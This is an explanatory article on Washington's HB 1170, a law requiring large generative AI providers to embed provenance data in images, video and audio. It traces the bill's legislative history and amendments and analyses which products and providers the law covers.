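# Washington's AI content provenance law (HB 1170)

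## What the law says and when it takes effect

Washington's House Bill 1170 requires the makers of widely used generative AI systems to put provenance data (information about a file's origin and history) into the images, video and audio those systems create or materially alter. Governor Bob Ferguson signed the bill on March 24, 2026, and it takes effect on February 1, 2027. Only the state attorney general can enforce the requirement under the Consumer Protection Act, Washington's general law against unfair or deceptive business practices.

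The enacted text, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026), requires a provider to include the data only "to the extent commercially and technically reasonable". The act does not cover written text. It places no duty on the person who types a request into an image generator, or on a website merely because AI pictures circulate there. A separate section requires public agencies to tell consumers when they are interacting with an AI system.

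The enacted text requires data in the content but does not expressly require a detection tool, a free public service that tells a user whether content came from the provider's own system. Some news reports get this wrong. Sanford (2026), in *Gov. Ferguson signs some of Washington's first AI regulations into law*, told KNKX radio listeners that large developers will have to offer tools for detecting AI media, and Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* listed the same duty. Earlier drafts included that duty. A Senate committee removed it before the final votes, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report*, and the staff summary of the act as passed, *House Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), mentions no such tool.

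### Provenance data, metadata and watermarks

In the art trade, provenance is the record of where a painting came from and who has owned it. Provenance data does a similar job for a digital file. The act defines it as data that is embedded in digital content or included in the content's metadata for the purpose of verifying "authenticity, origin, or history of modification". These purposes are alternatives, so data can fit the definition without including a full editing history.

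Section 2 of the act also requires that the data let a user assess whether the provider's own system created or materially altered the content. That is a narrower question than whether a picture is true. HB 1170 does not cover genuine photographs with false captions, which can mislead people as badly as synthetic ones.

The act uses the words "metadata" and "watermarking" but defines neither. Metadata is descriptive information stored with a file but separate from the picture or sound itself. For a photo taken on a phone, it includes the date, the time and often the place.

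A watermark is a signal in the pixels or the sound. It can be visible, like a stock photo agency's name printed across a preview image. In discussions of AI content, the word usually means a hidden watermark, which changes the picture or sound too slightly for a person to notice but leaves a pattern that software can find.

A provider may use either method. The act gives one example of an acceptable standard, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) specification, which sets out how to attach a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits. The act does not require a label that viewers would see just by looking at a picture.

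### The problem Shavers and Ferguson described

Rep. Clyde Shavers, a Democrat from Clinton, was the bill's prime sponsor. He made his case most fully in Washington House Democrats' *House Passes Shavers' bill on AI content notification* (2026), a February statement after the first House vote. His main argument was that AI can now imitate a face or a voice so well that transparency has become a form of protection for viewers, and that "people deserve a clear notice. Every time." He also said he wanted to keep real creative work from being "drowned out" by machine output.

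The enacted law falls short of the sponsor's aim of "every time." It applies only to systems with more than a million monthly users, excludes minor edits, and lets providers comply by using data that people see only if they look for it.

According to the staff summary in the Washington State Legislature's bill report, supporters told the House technology committee that popular social media tools make deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio of real people). They said these tools can spread disinformation, ruin reputations and cause emotional harm.

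Ferguson's remarks at the signing closely followed the February statement, in places almost word for word. The Spokesman-Review's *Ferguson signs AI protection bills as public increasingly embraces the technology* quotes him saying that AI content has "rapidly proliferated" online and that Washingtonians should know "what is human-made and what is machine-generated". He also drew on his own experience. According to Nickelsburg (2026), in *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors*, a report for the Seattle public radio station KUOW, he described looking at something on his phone and wondering, "Is that AI, or is it real?" He said he considered himself a reasonably discerning person but still found it "virtually impossible these days" to tell, and he asked his audience to imagine a teenager trying to do it.

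These statements carry more weight than usual as evidence of purpose because the act has no purpose section. An earlier draft, Washington State Legislature's *Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026), opened with findings that providers already had the technology to label or detect content from their own models, and that reliable provenance data would help the public judge whether synthetic content is accurate and authentic, and so reduce the risk of misinformation. The Legislature dropped those findings, and the final text starts with definitions. A court trying to determine the law's purpose will have to rely on its operative text and the surrounding record. Press statements and signing remarks are a weak part of that record, and the House staff report carries a notice that it is not a statement of legislative intent.

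### From first filing to signature

Shavers and eight cosponsors submitted the bill on January 6, 2025, before the session opened. It had its first reading a week later and went to the House Committee on Technology, Economic Development, & Veterans (Washington State Legislature, *House Bill 1170*, 2025). The committee held a hearing on January 17 and recommended a rewritten version on January 28.

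The bill then stalled. By late March, Shavers was saying that neither HB 1170 nor a related bill, HB 1168, which would have made developers disclose the material behind their AI systems, would pass that year. Whidbey News-Times' *Future of AI bills uncertain* (2025) reported that both would return automatically in the next session. The Washington Legislature works in two-year cycles, so a bill that stalls in the first year can resume in the second without a new filing. HB 1170 was therefore numbered in 2025 but enacted in 2026, and documents from both years have the same name.

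In January 2026 the technology committee replaced the text a second time, with seven members in favor and four against. The Appropriations Committee backed the same version on February 2, with 18 members in favor and nine against. The full House passed the bill 56 to 37 on February 13.

The Senate changed the text again and passed it 46 to 3 on March 4. Because the House had passed a different version, it had to vote on the Senate's changes. It approved them, a step called concurrence, 55 to 38 on March 11, one day before the session was scheduled to end.

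The Senate's amendments removed the detection tool requirement, a real concession to providers, and the bill drew almost no opposition there. But in the House, the number of votes against the amended bill rose by one. House opponents may have objected to the basic idea of a provenance mandate more than to any single duty in it, though the vote counts alone can't confirm this.

Ferguson signed the act on the morning of Tuesday, March 24, and the Secretary of State's office filed it the next day. KNKX reported that he signed it on Wednesday, but the official list of bill actions from the Washington Governor's Office (2026) confirms Tuesday.

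The whole act, including the notice requirement for government agencies, takes effect on February 1, 2027, a little over ten months after it was signed. There is no phase-in period, and no later date for newer or smaller providers.

### The chatbot law and the governor's role

Ferguson also signed HB 2225 the same day. It regulates companion chatbots, which are AI systems that converse in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship with a user over time. Starting January 1, 2027, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is not human, have a protocol for responding to suicidal statements, and give minors extra protections. A general-purpose assistant can fall under both laws, with HB 2225 covering its conversations with users and HB 1170 covering the pictures it makes for them.

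Official documents identify HB 2225, but not HB 1170, as a bill Governor Ferguson requested. Reports of the joint signing have confused the two, and Nickelsburg wrote that Ferguson asked legislators to craft HB 1170. *Governor Ferguson announces slate of 6 Governor Request Bills for 2026*, published by the Washington Governor's Office in January 2026, lists the six bills he formally requested that year, including HB 2225 but not HB 1170. The printed text of HB 2225 also includes the words "by request of Governor Ferguson" after its sponsors' names, while HB 1170 has no such line.

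The timing is also evidence against the KUOW account. Shavers prefiled HB 1170 nine days before Ferguson became governor on January 15, 2025. Ferguson may have encouraged the bill informally during the 2026 session, and he clearly supported it by the time he signed it, but Shavers appears to have initiated it. The governor's own bill was HB 2225.

### How to cite the act, and what each section does

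HB 1170 is chapter 167, Laws of 2026, in Washington's session laws, which print each year's acts as the Legislature passed them. The act creates two new chapters in the Revised Code of Washington (RCW), which arranges the law in force by subject. One is in Title 19, which deals with business regulation, and the other is in Title 42, which deals with public officers and agencies. The act leaves both chapters unnumbered because the state's code reviser assigns the numbers after enactment. Neither has a confirmed RCW number as of early December 2026, so the safe way to cite a provision is by chapter 167 and its section number.

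The full title, Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170, helps distinguish the enacted law from its drafts. "Second substitute" means that a committee replaced the text twice, and "engrossed" means that the House then wrote floor amendments into it. The Senate amended the engrossed version too, so the title alone doesn't identify the final text, which has the words "as amended by the Senate" and the chapter number on its first pages.

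The act is short, with nine sections over four pages. Unlike HB 2225, it has neither findings nor a severability clause, which keeps the rest of an act in force if a court strikes down one part.

| Section | What it does | Place in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defines artificial intelligence, covered provider, generative artificial intelligence and provenance data | Title 19 |
| 2 | Requires covered providers to include provenance data and to make it difficult to remove; says they need not include information about identifiable people; defines "materially altered" | Title 19 |
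| 3 | Protects trade secrets and confidential information; excludes business-to-business uses, sales, licensing and distribution | Title 19 |
| 4 | Voids any waiver of the act's provisions; gives the attorney general the power to enforce it | Title 19 |
| 5 | Exempts products that provide only video game or interactive experiences, and systems used solely for upscaling, noise reduction or compression | Title 19 |
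| 6 | Requires government agencies to tell consumers that they are interacting with an AI system | Title 42 |
| 7 | Places sections 1 to 5 and section 9 in a new chapter of Title 19 | None |
| 8 | Places section 6 in a new chapter of Title 42 | None |
| 9 | Sets the effective date of February 1, 2027 | Title 19 |

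## How the bill lost its detection tool requirement

For its first thirteen months, every draft of HB 1170 required AI companies to offer a free detection tool. The Senate Environment, Energy and Technology Committee removed that requirement on February 24, 2026, eleven days after the House passed the bill with it. The committee also removed two disclosure duties and a rule about licenses, and none of them was restored. Lawmakers temporarily removed other provisions, including the threshold of a million monthly users, which they cut in January 2026 and restored five weeks later, and enforcement under the Consumer Protection Act, which they restored after six days.

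| Version | Who had to comply | Main duties | Enforcement | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 bill | Makers of systems with over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users | Detection tool, visible label option, hidden disclosure, license rule | Consumer Protection Act, private lawsuits included | None stated, so 90 days after the session |
| 2025 substitute | Same, minus government agencies and tribal nations | Same | Same, but the attorney general had to allow 45 days to fix a curable violation | Same |
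| January 2026 second substitute | Companies above 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue, minus public entities and tribal nations | Same, in softer terms | Attorney general only, under the Consumer Protection Act | January 1, 2028 |
| House-passed text, February 13, 2026 | Same | Same, with different exemptions | Same | Same |
| Environment, Energy and Technology amendment, February 24 | Makers of systems with over 1,000,000 monthly users that consumers can use for personal purposes | Provenance data; notice from government agencies that use AI | Attorney general only, outside the Consumer Protection Act; up to $100,000 for violating an injunction | February 1, 2027 |
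| Ways and Means amendment, March 2 | Same, minus state, local and tribal governments | Same, with exemptions for games and upscaling | Attorney general only, under the Consumer Protection Act | Same |
| Final act | Same | Same, but the data must allow a user to assess whether the provider's system made or materially altered the content | Same | Same |

### The three original duties

The January 2025 bill followed a California law that, according to CalMatters, also requires makers of AI systems with over a million monthly visitors or users to offer a free detection tool. In a letter that also suggested revisions, Consumer Reports (2026) described the Washington bill's three main requirements as the detection tool, a visible label option and a hidden disclosure.

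The original bill required a detection tool that let users upload an image, video or audio file or link to one. The tool had to show any data in the file about the system involved, but nothing that could identify a particular user. It also needed an application programming interface, which lets other software send requests, so a newsroom could have checked files without visiting the provider's website. Providers had to collect feedback on how well the tool worked and use it in any improvements. They could not keep uploaded files for longer than they needed to comply.

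Each company's tool only had to recognize that company's output. Someone with a picture of unknown origin might have had to try one tool after another, and negative results from all of them would not have proved the picture was real.

The drafts required providers to offer users a visible label, called a "manifest disclosure", that clearly identified content as AI-generated. Users could decline the label, and those planning to deceive people presumably would. Providers also had to include a hidden "latent disclosure", whatever the user chose. It had to give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, as far as was feasible and reasonable. Both disclosures had to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technology allowed.

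The provider's tool had to detect the hidden disclosure. A provider that licensed its system to another company also had to require the licensee by contract to keep the disclosure working. If the provider learned that a licensee had modified the system so that it could no longer add the disclosure, the provider had 96 hours to revoke the license, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. This would have made AI companies responsible for policing their customers, at least once they knew about a breach.

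### Two rewrites in the House committee

*Substitute House Bill 1170* (Washington State Legislature, 2025), the House technology committee's first rewrite, left the three duties almost unchanged. It excluded government agencies and tribal nations from the definition of covered provider. It also gave companies a right to cure, which required the attorney general to notify a company and wait 45 days before suing over a violation that could be fixed.

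At the January 2025 hearing, opponents had asked for a chance to cure violations and objected to private lawsuits, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1170* (2025). The substitute granted only the chance to cure, since the waiting period applied to the attorney general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

The second substitute, in January 2026, made larger changes, replacing the count of users with tests of computing power and revenue. To be covered, a company had to use, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations, including those for later fine-tuning, to train a foundation model (a general model on which developers build other systems). The company also had to offer the public a generative AI system built on that model and, together with its affiliates, have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

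The Washington State Legislature's second substitute covered only companies that met all of these conditions. A small firm's image generator could have had tens of millions of users worldwide without being covered, though it would have met the user threshold in the 2025 drafts.

The rewrite also made the duties easier to meet. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1170* (2026) compares it with the original. Visible labels now had to be "difficult to remove", and hidden disclosures had to be either difficult to remove or recoverable. Providers had to consider users' feedback on the tool but no longer had to incorporate it. A tool built to comply with another law would count in Washington if it was reasonably similar, so a company could have used its California tool in both states. The committee also protected providers from liability when a disclosure was lost unintentionally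 despite their reasonable efforts to preserve it.

The revised bill protected companies from private lawsuits by letting only the attorney general sue under the Consumer Protection Act. It also removed their 45-day right to cure violations and moved the start date to January 1, 2028.

### Twenty amendments on the House floor

Representatives filed 20 amendments for the floor debate on February 13, according to FastDemocracy's *Informing users when content is developed or modified by artificial intelligence*, a bill-tracking page. The House adopted four and rejected 12, and the sponsors withdrew the other four.

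Two of the rejected amendments would have let federal action decide when the duties began or ended. In amendment 1638 to Washington State Legislature's *2SHB 1170* (2026), Rep. Penner proposed to suspend all three duties until the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology published a final standard on hidden provenance data. The amendment set no deadline for the agency, so the duties could have been suspended indefinitely.

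Rep. Keaton's amendment 1643 would have ended the bill's requirements once Congress enacted legislation "that specifically relates to digital content provenance". The amendment did not require the federal law to impose any duties so, read literally, it could have ended Washington's requirements even if Congress only funded research on provenance. The final act does not include this condition.

The House also rejected Penner's amendment 1642, which would have restored the 45-day right to cure. Keaton's amendment 1645 would have required the attorney general to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that disclosures were feasible before suing over their absence. Rep. Couture's amendment 1646 would have excused providers when a human user substantially modified the content and the disclosures did not survive. Penner also proposed exemptions for "beta" and experimental systems in their first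 twelve months, and for disclosures that would make content less compatible with screen readers and similar aids.

One withdrawn proposal, Rep. Waters's amendment 1673, would have treated people as injured if a detection tool wrongly identified their human-made work as AI output, unless the provider corrected the error within seven days. The Senate later removed the tool from the bill, which eliminated the specific risk behind the proposal.

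The four adopted amendments changed the bill's scope:

- Rep. Barnard's amendment 1551 exempted systems licensed for a company's internal use from the license rule.
- Barnard's amendment 1552 ended an exemption for services that provide only television, streaming or movies.
- Couture's amendment 1647 exempted systems used solely for upscaling, noise reduction or compression.
- Rep. Volz's amendment 1670 exempted real-time translation of text or speech from the disclosure duties.

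Barnard, Couture and Volz had all opposed the bill in committee, and none of them voted for it on the floor, although it included their amendments. The final act keeps the upscaling exemption, and the television exemption remains deleted. The act drops the translation exemption, although it covers audio. The Washington State Legislature's staff summary of the House-passed text still lists the three original duties and the license rule, so the bill that went to the Senate had changed but kept its basic design.

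### What the Senate removed and what it restored

The Environment, Energy and Technology Committee replaced that design with a single main duty. Its amendment to Washington State Legislature's *E2SHB 1170* (2026) required providers to include provenance data in images, video and audio, "to the extent commercially and technically reasonable", and to make the data difficult to remove. The amendment removed the detection tool requirement, the visible label option and the license rule. It also removed the list of facts that the hidden disclosure had to contain, so the law does not require providers to record the system's version or the time of creation.

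Earlier drafts had mostly limited the duties to what was technically feasible. The committee added commercial reasonableness to the central duty itself, so a provider can argue about cost as well as technology. It also protected trade secrets, excluded business-to-business uses, and added the sentence that treats the C2PA specification as an acceptable standard. The new provenance duty is broader than the old hidden disclosure duty in one respect, since it applies to content that a provider's system materially altered as well as content it "created".

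The committee restored the million-user threshold and moved the start date eleven months earlier, to February 1, 2027. It added the notice duty for government agencies and took enforcement out of the Consumer Protection Act. The attorney general could still sue, but the only civil penalty in the text was up to $100,000 for a provider that violated an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something).

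The committee's text did not exclude government bodies or exempt video games or upscaling. At the Ways and Means hearing on February 27, the state technology agency WaTech testified that it lacked the resources to meet the technical requirements and suggested exempting state agencies. The attorney general's office warned that its costs would rise unless the Legislature restored the investigative tools and cost recovery in previous drafts. Both statements appear in the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026).

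Ways and Means responded to both agencies in its own rewrite three days later. Its amendment to *E2SHB 1170* (2026) excluded state, local and tribal governments from the definition of covered provider and put enforcement back under the Consumer Protection Act, still by the attorney general alone. It removed the separate $100,000 penalty from the operative text and restored the clause that voids waivers and the exemptions for games and upscaling. It also cut the words "but are not limited to" from the list of minor modifications, which could narrow the range of edits outside the law.

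When the bill reached the Senate floor on March 4, senators worked from the Ways and Means text and ruled the first committee's amendment out of order. The full Senate therefore never adopted the version with the $100,000 penalty.

Senator Liias then offered amendment 880 to *E2SHB 1170* (2026), which added one sentence. Under it, the provenance data "must allow a user to assess" whether the provider's system created or materially altered the content. The wording comes almost directly from the 2025 bill's first requirement for the detection tool, but Liias applied it to the data instead of the tool.

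Under the committee text, which lacked that sentence, a provider could arguably have complied by including an editing history that didn't show whether its own AI was involved, because data need serve only one of the purposes listed in the definition of provenance data. The Senate adopted the amendment, and the sentence is in the final act.

### How companies and advocates changed position

Legislative staff combine each side's testimony into a single summary, so the records show who supported or opposed the bill but rarely who made a particular argument. In January 2025 the opponents were four business groups (the Washington Technology Industry Association, TechNet, the Washington Retail Association and the Chamber of Progress) and a free speech group, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression. Their combined testimony included the claims that the bill required technology that did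 not exist and would turn providers into "the AI police".

Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which advocates for AI transparency laws, testified in favor at that hearing and at two more in 2026. Supporters said the bill would match California's standard and apply only to the largest providers, many of which already faced similar requirements in the European Union. A second Transparency Coalition witness joined Jaisimha at the Senate hearing on February 20. Supporters there called the bill "narrow and practical" and said developers already had the necessary tools. A representative of the Washington State Labor Council also testified in favor, and the summary mentions the danger digital impersonation poses to workers' jobs.

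As supporters said, companies could already add data to files, but opponents pointed out that no method kept it there permanently. The 2025 wording, "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", made this a serious objection. The final act calls for reasonable methods and accepts common standards, which addresses much of the objection but weakens the protection.

TechNet was the first major opponent to soften its position, testifying as "other" instead of opposed in January 2026. The Washington Technology Industry Association stayed opposed longer. Its representative, Amy Harris, was the only witness at the Appropriations hearing on January 26. She welcomed some changes but said that new definitions created ambiguity, and she preferred the enforcement mechanism in earlier versions. This was probably because of the 45-day right to cure, although the staff summary of her testimony doesn't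 mention it.

On February 20, Harris, the Association of Washington Business and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression were the three opponents of the House text. In their combined testimony, they called it "unworkable". One week later, Harris and TechNet's Rose Feliciano testified in favor of the rewritten bill. In the summary of their testimony, supporters praised its reasonableness standards, its focus on large public providers and its use of existing commercial frameworks. The main change between the two hearings was that the committee removed the old duties, which most likely explains the industry's support.

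Washington Retail also shifted, though less far, from opposition to neutrality. Its *AI bills signed into law as Olympia’s focus on artificial intelligence grows* (2026) attributes this to work with Shavers and other business groups, and cites the final bill's focus on large providers and its limits on business-to-business uses.

The rewrite also drew new opposition from the Association of Washington Cities, whose *Action needed* (2026) asked members to urge the House to reject the Senate's version, arguing that the notice duty for local governments was an unfunded mandate. The final House vote gives little sign that this campaign changed the outcome. Fosse, Morgan and Nance had voted for the February text but were not among the 55 representatives who accepted the Senate's changes. Those 55 did include Rule and Walen, who had not supported the earlier text.

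### Where common errors come from

Many wrong statements about the act would have been correct for an earlier draft. The detection tool that KNKX and Axios described was in every version through the House-passed text. The mandatory visible label option and the 96-hour license rule also come from earlier drafts. The $500 million revenue test and the 10^26-operation threshold were only in the second substitute and the House-passed text. Claims that private citizens can sue under the Consumer Protection Act match the 2025 drafts, and claims of a 45-day right to cure match only that year's substitute.

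Ungovr's *Washington* gives the wrong start date, January 1, 2028, although its summary mentions "materially altered" media and the government notice duty, both of which came from the Senate. The House staff report on the bill as amended by the Senate could have misled even a careful reader, because it lists the new date of February 1, 2027 among the changes but gives the old one in its line for the effective date.

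The $100,000 penalty began in the first Senate committee's text as a penalty for violating an injunction. Ways and Means deleted it from the bill but left it in the explanatory note at the end of its amendment. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026), in the edition on the bill as passed by the Senate, then presented it as a general limit on fines for violating the act. The final text has no such limit, and the House staff report on the bill the Legislature passed doesn't mention one.

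The same explanatory notes say that a covered provider must have over a million users "within Washington". Under the operative text, the system must be publicly accessible in Washington, but the users can be anywhere. The note on Liias's amendment refers to content created or altered "by AI", but the sentence it explains concerns only the provider's own system.

The act's official title can mislead because it refers to "informing users", while the final act has no general duty to show people a notice when they view AI content. The phrase has been in the title since the January 2025 bill and remained after the Senate removed the visible label option. MLex's *Washington state enacts two AI safety, disclosure laws* (2026) used similar wording when it reported that AI operators will have to "inform users when content is developed or modified with AI".

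## Who counts as a covered provider

HB 1170 puts its provenance duties only on a "covered provider". Section 1 of the Washington State Legislature's enacted text defines this as any individual or organization that "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system with more than a million monthly users. The system must also be publicly accessible to consumers in Washington for personal use. The definition excludes state, local and tribal governments. Sections 3 and 5 also exclude business-to-business dealings, products that provide only games or "interactive experiences", and systems used solely for upscaling, noise reduction or compression.

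A company that fails any one test has no provenance duty. The act sets no minimum for revenue or staff, so a single developer with a very popular app could qualify. The Senate dropped earlier tests of computing power and revenue. The makers of the best-known AI assistants meet every test. Most of the doubtful cases are companies that build on someone else's model or have close to a million users.

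### What the act means by generative AI

The act defines generative AI as technology that uses machine learning, or other techniques "of similar or greater complexity", to generate images, audio or video. The definition omits text, so the law doesn't apply to a chatbot that produces only text, however many people use it. The original 2025 bill included text in its definition but required disclosures only for images, video and audio.

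The final definition is broader than the drafts in another respect, because it requires neither imitation nor novelty. The 2025 bill covered systems whose output imitates their training data, and the January 2026 draft covered systems that generate "novel data or content based on a foundation model". Read literally, the final definition includes ordinary software such as the many navigation apps and screen readers that use machine learning to produce a spoken voice, since that voice is audio. It also includes a chatbot that reads its answers aloud, even if its maker calls it a text assistant.

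Chatbots can raise a similar question when they write code that a web browser turns into a chart or simple illustration. The model produces only text, and conventional software draws the picture. It is unclear whether the two together count as technology that uses machine learning to generate images.

The act defines "generative artificial intelligence" but not "system", which is the most troublesome omission in section 1. "System" could mean the trained model or the finished product that people open on their phones. The legislature's January 2026 draft described a company that uses a foundation model to "create, code, or otherwise produce" a generative AI system, which implies that the system is the product built on the model. The act keeps those verbs but no longer mentions a foundation model, so the draft's usage is helpful but not decisive evidence.

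### Counting a million monthly users

A system must have more than one million users to be covered, so one with exactly one million is not. The act gives no method for counting users, though the law firm Summit Law Group calls the threshold "relatively clear".

The most important uncertainty is whether users outside Washington count. The explanatory notes to both Senate committee amendments, the first from the Environment, Energy and Technology Committee, limit the count to users "within Washington", but the operative text sets no geographic limit.

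Legislative staff repeated both versions. The Washington State Legislature's report on the Senate committee votes limits the count to Washington in its list of changes, but not in its summary of the definition. The final staff summary for the House applies the Washington limit only to accessibility.

A worldwide count is the better reading. The notes are not part of the enacted text, and the Ways and Means note is wrong about the $100,000 penalty. The 2025 bill had the same sentence structure, and its reference to the state applied to where a system is accessible. The practical difference is large. If an app's million users were spread evenly across the United States, roughly 24,000 of them would live in Washington. Under a Washington-only count, a system would need about one in eight state residents to use it every month, which few products could achieve. A company in a dispute with the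 attorney general could still cite the notes and supporters' description of the bill as aimed at large providers.

The act also doesn't specify which month counts. It covers a system that "has" over a million monthly users, but sets no measurement date or averaging period. The revenue test in the January 2026 draft was more precise, using the preceding calendar year. Suppose a portrait app has 300,000 users in March, 1.5 million in April, and 400,000 by June. On a literal reading, its maker is a covered provider in April but not in June, and has no grace period in which to add provenance data. Summit similarly warns that a fast-growing system may cross the threshold quickly.

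Summit also finds it unclear how to count users across a company's products, and suggests that they might be added together. The act only partly supports this, because it counts the users of a system, not of a company. It also omits the phrase "together with any affiliates", which was in the earlier revenue test. The Senate's explanatory notes also blur the distinction by referring to a person or entity with a million users. Under the act's wording, two image apps with 600,000 users each, running on different models, should stay below the threshold even if one company owns both. If they share a model, the attorney general could argue that the model is the system and that it has up to 1.2 million users, less any people who use both apps.

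The same uncertainty arises within a single product. A chatbot might have five million monthly users, of whom only 200,000 ever ask for a picture. Its maker is covered if the system is the whole chatbot, but not if the system is just the image generator inside it.

It is also unsettled who counts as a user. The 2025 bill counted "monthly visitors or users", and the Senate left out "visitors" when it restored the threshold. This suggests that someone who visits the website without generating anything doesn't count. It is less clear whether business users count. The words "consumers for personal use" describe who can access the system, and the count isn't limited to consumers. A design tool with 900,000 users at corporate customers and 200,000 home users could therefore pass the threshold. Its maker would argue that section 3 bars applying the chapter to business-to-business uses, and that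 this must include the count.

A company that crosses the threshold with one system may also have to add provenance data to content from its smaller ones. Section 2 requires the data in content from "the covered provider's generative artificial intelligence system", without repeating the million-user test. If a company has a widely used chatbot and a small experimental video tool, the chatbot makes it a covered provider, and a strict reading could require it to add the data to the tool's videos too. It seems more natural to read "system" in section 2 as the one that met the test in section 1, but the act doesn't make this explicit.

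These questions don't matter in Washington for a provider with well under a million users, however they are counted. Its small size may not exempt it elsewhere, since California removed its own million-user threshold on September 30, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

### Access in Washington, personal use and public bodies

A paid system can still be "publicly accessible". A subscription that anyone in Washington can buy would seem to qualify, while a closed trial for invited testers would not. Calling an open product a "beta" doesn't change whether it qualifies under the act.

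A company could avoid being covered by the law by blocking users in Washington. Rep. Penner's amendment 1666, in the Washington State Legislature's records of the House debate, would have expressly allowed this for providers unable to comply. The House rejected the amendment, but that doesn't make blocking illegal. The act doesn't require a company to serve the state, and a system that people there can't reach isn't publicly accessible to them. The act doesn't specify how effective the block has to be, which matters because people can disguise their location with a virtual private network.

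The Senate's first rewrite added the requirement that the system be open "to consumers for personal use", which was not in the 2025 bill. This excludes tools offered only to corporate customers. The act defines neither "consumer" nor "personal use". A provider might reserve its product for professionals in its terms of service, but this is unlikely to be much of a defense if anyone can pay to sign up and use it to make birthday cards.

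The definition excludes state, local and tribal governments, even if they build a popular system themselves. Penner's amendment 1636 would have removed an earlier version of this exclusion, but the House rejected it too, according to the Washington State Legislature's copy. The exclusion doesn't list federal agencies, although a state's power to regulate them is a separate constitutional question. It also doesn't cover a private contractor that builds an image generator for a city, which would have to rely on one of the other tests to fall outside the definition.

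### What the exclusions cover

Section 3 excludes "any business-to-business uses, sales, licensing, or distribution" of generative AI systems. The January 2026 draft had a narrower exclusion, for systems "licensed or sold for business-to-business purposes". Because the act excludes uses and transactions rather than the systems themselves, the same image generator can be covered when a parent uses it at home but not when an advertising agency uses it under a corporate contract. The act doesn't require the provider to mark the agency's pictures, even if they reach millions of people.

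Summit describes the act's exceptions as narrow and advises companies not to rely on them too heavily. That advice is sound for games and upscaling, but the business-to-business exception isn't narrow as written. It's also unclear which uses it covers. An employee who makes slides for colleagues is using the system within one business, but the employer bought it from another. A self-employed illustrator with an ordinary consumer subscription is even harder to classify. Providers will probably go by the type of account, which is easy to check, but the act doesn't specify that test.

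Section 5 exempts any product, service, website or app that provides "exclusively video game or interactive experiences". The act doesn't define "interactive experiences", but the term probably covers products that resemble games, along with the one example in the text, selling goods or services directly to consumers online. In the everyday sense, almost all software is interactive, including every image generator. Exempting all of it would make the law ineffective, and courts generally avoid interpretations that do that.

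That example first appeared in the January 2026 draft. Washington Retail's account of the final version mentions "certain consumer-facing exclusions", which probably means online shops. A furniture store's website that shows a sofa in the customer's own living room therefore appears exempt, but a marketplace that also offers a general image generator does not, because it isn't exclusively a shop. The example also can't sensibly cover every company that sells a service online, because an AI company could then exempt itself by selling image credits through its website. The Washington State Legislature's report on the bill as passed by the Senate omits the word "exclusively", which makes the exemption seem much wider than it is.

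The other exemption in section 5 is for systems "used solely for upscaling, noise reduction, or compression". Upscaling means enlarging a picture and filling in the missing detail. An AI upscaler is exempt even if it invents that detail, such as eyelashes or skin texture that the camera never recorded. The exemption applies to whole systems, so a photo editor that offers upscaling among many other AI features doesn't qualify. A separate list in section 2 deals with individual minor edits. It is unclear whether "used solely" refers to the maker's intended purpose or to what customers actually do.

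### Eleven kinds of product

| Product | What decides it | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot that makes images, with hundreds of millions of users | User count | Yes |
| Chatbot with written output only | Definition of generative AI | No |
| The same chatbot with a synthetic voice | Definition of generative AI | Probably, above a million users |
| Specialist image or voice generator open to the public | User count | Yes if well above a million; unclear near the threshold |
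| Image generator open only to corporate customers | Personal-use test and business-to-business clause | No |
| AI tool that only enlarges or cleans up photos | "Used solely" | No |
| Online shop's virtual fitting room | "Exclusively" | Probably not |
| Image editor sold to businesses and consumers | Business-to-business clause | Consumer use yes, above a million users; business use no |
| Generator inside a game | "Exclusively" | No if the product is only a game; otherwise unclear |
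| Open-weight model that people run at home | User count | Unclear |
| Consumer app built on another company's model | Who "produces" the system | Unclear |

The first row is the easiest to assess. OpenAI and Google have each reported hundreds of millions of users for ChatGPT and Gemini, so it doesn't matter whether the figures are monthly or weekly. The largest assistants might meet the threshold even if only users in Washington counted. Headline figures can mislead for specialist generators, because a company that announces three million registered accounts may have far fewer monthly users.

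Some image editors sold to both consumers and businesses have a generative fill feature, which adds new content to a part of a photo the user selects. The maker of such an editor must include provenance data for consumers but may leave it out for corporate accounts. This leaves the maker with a mostly practical choice between running two versions and including the data for everyone. Including it for everyone is probably simpler, and it avoids having to decide whether a wedding photographer with a personal subscription is a business.

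Whether a game is exempt depends on the word "exclusively". A game that generates its own scenery is exempt, but the exemption applies to each product separately, so a portrait app from the same studio would not be covered by it. The exemption is harder to apply to platforms where players make things. Passoja (2026), in *Legislation Presentation*, warned the makers of virtual worlds that California's game exemption, as it then stood, was "all or nothing". On his reading, a single character creator or uploaded costume would end the exemption for the whole product, and Roblox and Fortnite Creative were not exempt. Passoja lists patents in digital identity verification in his credentials, so he has some commercial interest in a strict reading.

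His conclusion doesn't directly apply to Washington, because California's exemption covered only "non-user-generated" experiences and Washington's has no such limit. A world built by its players can still be exclusively a video game under Washington's law. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when the platform adds something that isn't part of a game, such as a general image generator whose pictures players can download and post elsewhere.

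### Open-weight models

The maker of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. The maker clearly produces the model, and a free public download is probably accessible to consumers for personal use. The number of users is harder to establish. A downloaded model doesn't have to send usage data to its maker, who may know how many times people have downloaded it but not how many use it each month. Download counts don't show this, because one copy may sit unused while another runs a website with thousands of customers. The attorney general would therefore have trouble proving that such a model has over a million users, and even an honest maker might not know whether it does.

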